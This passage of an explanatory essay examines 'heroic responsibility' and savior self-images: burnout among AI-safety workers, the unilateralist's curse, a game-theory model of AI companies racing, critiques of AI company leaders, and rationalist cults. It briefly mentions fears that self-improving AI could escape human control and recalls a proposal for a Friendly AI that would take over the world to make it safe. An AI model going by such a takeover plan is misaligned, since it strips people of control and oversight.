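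The EA Global founder fits at least two of these descriptions, so his case doesn't show which is right. It does suggest that returning to old pleasures is not enough if people do it only for the sake of their work. Hindsight is also a problem, because almost anyone who has burned out can find a value they neglected or a reason they felt unable to leave. To test the explanations fairly, researchers would have to question people before they burn out and see which answers predict it.

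### Heroic responsibility in a hospital

Most of these remedies involve feeling less answerable for the outcome. Heroic responsibility involves feeling more answerable, and LessWrong users debated whether it makes sense for a nurse. Suppose she thinks a doctor has prescribed the wrong dose. If she reports it and forgets about it, the patient may die. But if she stays after every shift to check her colleagues' work, she will soon be too tired to look after her own patients.

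One participant argued that heroic responsibility suits fictional heroes, who can upset the world order and get away with it. In a good hospital, the participant said, a patient's health never depends on one person choosing to be heroic. Staff should work on habits and teams, knowing that others who reason as they do will make the same choice.

Another participant thought this was heroic responsibility, properly understood. If Harry cared most about improving a health system, he would do whatever improved it most, however dull. The participant attributed his melodrama to ego. By this standard, a nurse who changes the handover routine so that the next shift catches wrong doses has done more than one who stays late.

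The two would therefore recommend much the same conduct, but they might still disagree about blame. Even a good routine sometimes fails, and if the nurse is always at fault when it does, she again takes the blame for something she can't control. A hospital can expect her to pursue a problem until someone has dealt with it without expecting her to feel guilty about every death on the ward. People who worry about extinction have a harder time, because they often believe nobody competent is in charge. This belief makes heroic responsibility more appealing to them, but it also leaves them with nobody they trust to take over when they need to rest.

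### Is the fear really about AI?

In 2022 a LessWrong writer proposed a more personal explanation, that terror about AI has an emotional source that has little to do with AI. The body's alarm system, with its pounding heart and quick breathing, prepares a person to act within minutes. If nothing she does in those minutes can save her, he argued, the alarm is not a response to her real situation. He thought it came from an inner pain, and that people distract themselves from that pain by thinking about the end of the world, much as an alcoholic does by drinking. He had done this himself and been severely depressed. He advised people to "land on Earth and get sober" by gently paying attention to bodily feelings, a little at a time. He did not deny that AI may be dangerous, but he thought people in this state would only make matters worse.

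Some readers recognised themselves in the post. One had often brooded on AI strategy as a form of escape, and said that learning to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Others objected that he was generalising from his own case. One said they had no such inner experience but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another would have welcomed a post saying some people's fear has this source, but objected that this one told every frightened reader they were hallucinating.

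Another critic imagined someone who will die of thirst in a few days unless he can open the five-digit lock on the door of his room. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second takes almost 28 hours, so he should start now, although no particular minute matters. A defender replied that a pounding heart doesn't help anyone try codes. That shows the prisoner's alarm is unhelpful, but not that he is really afraid of something else.

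The same writer was more cautious in mid-2025. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that trauma from before they could speak may affect how some people see the world, but concedes that this may not be happening and would be hard to disprove. It also describes the same mismatch between responsibility and power without relying on a theory about childhood. Feeling that one must urgently solve a problem, while one's actions seem to have no effect on it, is "a formula for burnout".

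### What surveys have found

These accounts come from people who chose to write about their experiences and who may not be typical. For a 2026 podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good, Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

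Of those who answered, 59 percent had some experience of burnout, 68 percent had trouble switching off after work, and 56 percent felt guilt. Forty-five percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of such difficulties. Very few seemed to have a clinical depressive or anxiety disorder.

One would expect people who feel overly responsible to feel guilty and have trouble switching off, but these percentages don't show whether the respondents who felt guilty were the ones who burned out. "Some experience" of burnout could have lasted a month or a year. Even with a random sample of 80 people, the 59 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This sample was not random, and people who are struggling have more reason to answer questions about it.

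A larger survey had more positive results. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025) reports that most respondents to effective altruism's 2022 general survey described the movement's effect on their mental health as neutral or good. The effect did not differ significantly between more and less engaged members, or between people focused on near-term causes and those focused on the long-term future.

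If enormous stakes were the main cause of distress, the long-term group should have done worse, so this result counts against the theory. It is not decisive, since the analyses were quick and fear of AI may have grown since 2022. Wise and colleagues, who work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledge that the survey also under-represents people who left because of bad experiences. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone may gain friends and a purpose from the movement and still feel guilty on days off.

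Earlier surveys add little evidence about how common burnout is. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* draws on answers from 303 effective altruists and warns that its estimates are noisy. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* analyses 352 responses to a survey about the experiences of people who struggle with their mental health, so it can't measure how many people do. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, opened another survey in 2026 and promised to publish the results.

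Taking on the cause makes some people feel better. One LessWrong user tried to save the world for ethical reasons, not for fun, and became "way happier" afterward. According to Rodriguez, who hosted the episode, some of Greenberg's respondents also said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. This fits the idea of a mismatch between responsibility and power, because a person can narrow the gap by gaining some influence as well as by feeling less responsible.

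### Ordinary working conditions

Burnout may also have more ordinary causes. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a fair amount of burnout in the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workplace shared by people from many AI-safety organisations. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum compared Greenberg's figures with those from an international survey by *Nature*, in which 51 percent of postdocs had considered leaving academia because of work-related mental health concerns. Both fields have long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. The contributor added that AI-safety workers may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation flatters them.

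Another contributor objected that AI safety, unlike academia, has plenty of money. But a well-funded field can still offer newcomers little security. Of 647 people who had completed fellowships in AI safety or governance, 21.5 percent had done more than one. Many fellowships last only a few months, and then the fellow has to apply for something else. If this insecurity is the main problem, longer contracts would help more than reflecting on guilt. Finding out would require comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement, and Wise and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

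### What therapy can do

Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told the podcast's host about a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which patients constantly check the news and feel unable to slow down. Cognitive behavioural therapy often asks patients to weigh the evidence for a worry. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this doesn't help these patients, who have usually studied the danger already and concluded that it is real. The exercise may work better on their beliefs about themselves. A patient who is sure that people will die if she takes a weekend off has probably never examined the evidence for that.

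Greenberg also compares them to Olympic athletes, who would injure themselves if they trained at full effort every day, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to rest. People who feel they have no right to a day off may find this persuasive, but the EA Global founder rested for this reason and it didn't restore him. Greenberg's broader advice, as Rodriguez summarises it, is to balance all the things one values instead of subordinating them to a single moral goal.

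More than 150 effective altruists have taken part in group therapy programmes run by Rethink Wellbeing, which reports strong improvements in well-being over 12 weeks. But people often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have recovered in that time anyway. Only a comparison with similar people who had not yet started the programmes could separate their effect from ordinary recovery.

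## How a savior's self-image can distort decisions

Critics also charge that people who feel responsible for saving the world make worse decisions, and those decisions affect others, whereas burnout mainly harms the person who burns out. Effective altruists argued about this on their forum after one of them gave a talk urging organisers of university groups to take on more heroic responsibility.

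The speaker pointed out that nobody has the job of correcting society's course, and thought effective altruists should treat it as theirs. The speaker also thought the movement worries too much about mistakes and too little about missed opportunities. *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022) gives a similar reason for taking responsibility. Its author had hoped that serious people would step forward in a global crisis, but saw nobody do so during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even New Zealand, which coped very well, looked after its own citizens and left the rest of the world to others.

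### The record of heroic responsibility

One commenter admitted to often thinking this way but did not want to encourage it, because it seemed to have a bad track record. The commenter thought would-be heroes take on more than they can handle, cut corners that turn out to matter, and undervalue management and maintenance. Some leave useful jobs because they can't see how the work will solve everything, and others talk themselves into long shots.

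The commenter illustrated this with two sets of invented numbers. If 100 people each solve 1 percent of a problem, they solve all of it. If each of them tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 percent, 99 percent of it remains. In the second example, somebody accepts a bet because even a 1 percent chance of success would justify it, but the real chance is 0.0001 percent, so the estimate is 10,000 times too high. If success would be worth 1,000 times what the project costs, each dollar spent brings an average benefit of $10 at a 1 percent chance and a tenth of a cent at a 0.0001 percent chance.

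The commenter invented these numbers and had not measured what would-be heroes achieve. Someone else could as easily invent an example in which 100 specialists each perfect a part and nobody assembles the parts.

The speaker replied that people who take too little responsibility do far more harm, such as billionaires who could reduce poverty and don't. This harm is less visible because it comes from inaction. The speaker had also never heard of anyone refusing a job because it wouldn't solve everything.

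The commenter agreed that the wider world should think more like effective altruists, but said the warning was meant only for people who already do. This makes the dispute much narrower. An idle billionaire and a sleepless activist need opposite advice, and a talk at an effective-altruist retreat is more likely to reach the activist. The speaker was less sure, because most self-described effective altruists don't seem to put impact first when choosing careers or donating.

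Historical examples don't settle the matter either. Another commenter named Petrov as someone who did enormous good without being reckless. The speaker disagreed, and compared him with Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both men acted quickly, under uncertainty and against the view of people around them, when they could have told themselves it wasn't their job.

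But both also stopped something irreversible by using authority they already had. By the usual account, the submarine's captain needed Arkhipov's consent to fire. His case therefore supports requiring several people's agreement at least as well as it supports heroism.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the usual example on the other side. It collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been one of effective altruism's best-known donors and said he was making money to give it away. The speaker condemned FTX's conduct as reckless and unethical but still thought the movement lacked FTX's ambition and urgency.

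If Bankman-Fried meant what he said, he committed fraud despite wanting to do good on a vast scale, and that wish may have helped him excuse it. But people also commit fraud for ordinary reasons, so one case can't show that heroic responsibility was the cause. The clear difference between FTX and Petrov is that FTX gambled with customers' money without their consent.

### When any one person can act

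Even people with good intentions and fairly good judgment can do harm when each of them is able to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained why. Suppose ten scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus, and any of them could publish the details. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each scientist has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

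1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent

This is called the unilateralist's curse. None of the ten scientists has to be selfish, and their estimates of the value of publishing may be too low as often as too high, but the one with the highest estimate decides. If a sense of mission raised each scientist's chance of error to 20 percent, the chance that at least one would publish would be 89 percent.

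In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits before him.

A person who feels uniquely responsible may find the unilateralist's curse especially hard to notice. She sees that nobody else has acted and concludes that she must. But the others may have considered the same step and decided against it. If so, their inaction is evidence that she is wrong.

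Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the decision with the others, defer to them, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one worked example, the true values of possible actions and people's errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, for one above 1.

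*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already discourage people from acting alone. It gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their principle.

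The same arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose publishing would do good, but each of the ten scientists has only a 10 percent chance of seeing that. If any of them may publish, the chance that somebody does is again 65 percent. If six of them have to agree, it falls to about 1 in 7,000. A majority vote is therefore very good at preventing a harmful act that most people recognise as harmful, but it also makes a good act very unlikely when few people see its benefits.

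The choice between them depends on how bad the mistakes would be and whether anyone could undo them. If handwashing had been a mistake, doctors could have stopped, but nobody can withdraw the recipe for a virus once it is published. One reader of the essay suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own opinions but draw on many people's opinions before doing anything important.

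Another reader pointed out that the unilateralist's curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, had little reason to defer to officials whose conduct the papers exposed. Effective altruists have more reason to defer to one another because they largely share goals.

### Racing to save the world

A LessWrong writer argues that heroic responsibility, or a similar idea that doesn't come from Yudkowsky, helps explain why several companies are racing to build superintelligent AI. Each company thinks or says that it is trying to save the world, and together they impose the technology on people who never agreed to it.

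Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives a reason of this kind for building the powerful AI it warns about. In a passage that kouteiheika, a critic of the company, quoted on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be among the leaders rather than leave the field to less careful ones.

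Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, used game theory to work out where such reasoning leads. In his model, two rivals are developing AI with human-level abilities or better. The first to launch wins everything if its AI is safe, but if it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe. A company's gain from launching first, compared with letting its rival do so, is:

pV − I + D(p − q)

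V is the value of a safe AI to the winner, I is the cost of launching, and D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each company. The company thinks its own AI would be safe with probability p and its rival's with probability q. If it considers both equally safe, the last term is zero, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether it launches first, because a rival's failure would harm it as much as its own.

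If the company thinks it is safer than its rival, the last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is positive. Suppose launching costs 10 and the company thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable the AI must be for the company to launch it.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Launches above this value if it gives the rival 80 percent | Launches above this value if it gives the rival 75 percent | Launching is worth the risk above this value |
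|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 0 | 62.5 |

The last column shows how valuable an AI must be for the company to expect to gain from launching it, ignoring the rival. This figure rises when the harm from a catastrophe doubles. But once the rival is considered, the same change makes a company that thinks itself slightly safer than its rival willing to launch an AI of any value. In this model, the developers who most fear a catastrophe and most distrust their rivals have the strongest reason to hurry.

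If a company really is safer than its rival, and the rival would otherwise launch first, the company is right to go first. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Hurrying also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose such research makes an AI 63 percent likely to be safe after two years and 86 percent likely after four. A company that launches after two years to beat a rival it considers 5 percentage points less safe gives up the 23 points that two more years of research would have added.

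Tan presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the two are only loosely similar. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever performs it, whereas each of Tan's rival companies thinks the outcome depends on who goes first. That belief is closer to a savior complex, although the companies could hold it without any emotional attachment to being the savior.

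Like Anthropic's argument, the model rests on the assumption that the rival will press on. Tan mentions another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. They can reach a stable agreement to hold back if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of winning. Acting on the belief that AI is coming regardless can also help make it true, since each company that does so gives the others another reason to hurry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes such a cycle, in which companies loosen their safety commitments, development speeds up, and the companies then have more reason to loosen them again.

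### Heroes or ordinary executives?

Several LessWrong users replied that the leaders of AI companies are not taking heroic responsibility. One believed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are seeking global power and influence, which is different from taking responsibility for the world. This user thought that people moved by responsibility turn down power they don't need and keep working on a problem after others have given up, while people who mainly want power switch to whatever cause is fashionable.

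Such signs are hard to read in the leader of an AI company, because someone who wanted only to make AI safe might also seek money, staff and computers. The LessWrong writer asked whether this difference in motive matters much if power corrupts most people anyway. The user answered that it depends on the kind of power. Petrov had great influence over one narrow matter, while a billionaire can do so much that many people have a reason to manipulate him.

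Another reply was that ordinary motives are enough to explain what these leaders do. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. The LessWrong writer thought that if Altman believed the board was obstructing the mission, heroic responsibility would seem to oblige him to fight back. A critic answered that any founder might fight to keep his company.

Competition is another ordinary explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, was resigning from Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

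In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public protest against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, and of trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good". The signatories include MIRI president Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

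*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' charges that Anthropic advertises self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. This differs from Hendrycks's accusation, because a company that only pretends to care about safety has not convinced itself of anything. Both could be partly true of an organisation with many employees. The charges about pausing and lobbying don't depend on either, and anyone can check them against the company's policies and the bills.

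Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs AMI Labs, has made both kinds of accusation against Amodei. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a post in which LeCun claimed that Amodei exaggerates AI's dangers so that governments will ban openly released models and Amodei can "stay in control". Anthropic says it never sought such a ban. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), LeCun also described the circle around Amodei as a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself.

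LeCun's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 as too dangerous. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research at the time. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate the credibility of the model's texts out of 10. The full version scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so withholding only the full version would have prevented little deception. This suggests that OpenAI was too cautious, but it doesn't suggest that Amodei wanted control.

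LeCun and Amodei also disagree about the stakes. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun called Amodei "deluded". Someone who sees no danger of extinction will naturally look for another explanation for a rival's repeated warnings about it.

### Groups that believed they had to save the world

Some small groups have gone much further wrong than any company. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes several that grew out of the rationalist community. Brennan, who belongs to that community, interviewed ten people associated with such groups. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Another is Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology until some of its researchers came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals.

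Brennan thinks the enormous stakes of AI can lead to "a dangerous sense of grandiosity". The Zizians and the researchers at Leverage felt that they were among the most important people who had ever lived, and that minor details of their lives affected the fate of humanity. An interviewee who knew about the Zizians said this makes small things seem very big, but also big things seem small. A gunfight with the police could feel about as serious as an argument over the dishes.

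People can also see someone else as the savior. At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If they were right about him, almost any sacrifice to cure his depression was worth making, by the same reasoning the commenter applied to a long-shot project.

The same sense of importance can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He became a programmer and now donates to AI safety and global health.

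Brennan found that groups with practical work tended to stay healthy, even within Leverage, while groups that spent many hours analysing their members' minds tended not to. A programmer can see that she has made a mistake when her program doesn't run, but people who discuss their own importance in private may never discover theirs. However, Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence mainly to an obscure theory of decision-making under which one should always escalate when threatened.

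Ten interviews can't establish how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". To test this, someone would have to count the abusive groups in comparable communities, including communities whose members never saw themselves as saviors.

### Rules that still bind a hero

The LessWrong writer worried most that heroic responsibility weakens checks on power. Boards, courts and consent requirements limit the damage that mistaken people can do. Someone who has to get the job done no matter what has a reason to bypass a board that stands in the way. People who admire that attitude also find it harder to object when someone else does the same.

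Yudkowsky's defenders replied that his version leaves moral rules in force. They cited later fiction in which he describes a hero who will not give up his principles even to avoid failure. By that standard, a person who starts an AI company to join a race he considers doomed has misunderstood the idea. But Harry doesn't mention this limit in his speech to Hermione, and he dismisses school rules as an excuse. The LessWrong writer also recalled that Yudkowsky once proposed building a Friendly AI that would take over the world to make it safe. The writer argued that if even Yudkowsky misapplied his own idea, others will too.

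One user suggested adding a rule against actions that any notable group would consider very harmful. The writer thought the rule was untested and might be unworkable. The user doubted that existing checks make much difference to the race between AI companies.

Brennan recommends "ethical injunctions", which are rules against doing certain things even when there is a really good argument for them. People should be especially suspicious of a long, abstract argument that concludes it is acceptable to hurt others, or that nothing else matters. These rules are useful because people can follow them without estimating anything. Someone whose estimate of success is 10,000 times too high will get the calculation wrong, but she can still see that the money belongs to her customers.

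A company under pressure from rivals may need a rule that somebody else enforces. Tan proposes that developers hand over a large deposit before launching an AI, and forfeit the deposit if they launch without an independent safety certificate. In his model, this removes the incentive to launch too early only if the deposit is at least twice each company's loss from a catastrophe, so no company could deposit enough to cover human extinction.

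A smaller deposit would still help. In the example above, with two equally safe companies, if a company saw a 20 percent chance of losing a deposit of 50, the value at which it launches would rise from 12.5 to 25. The regulator would not have to decide whether the company's leaders wanted to save the world or simply to win.
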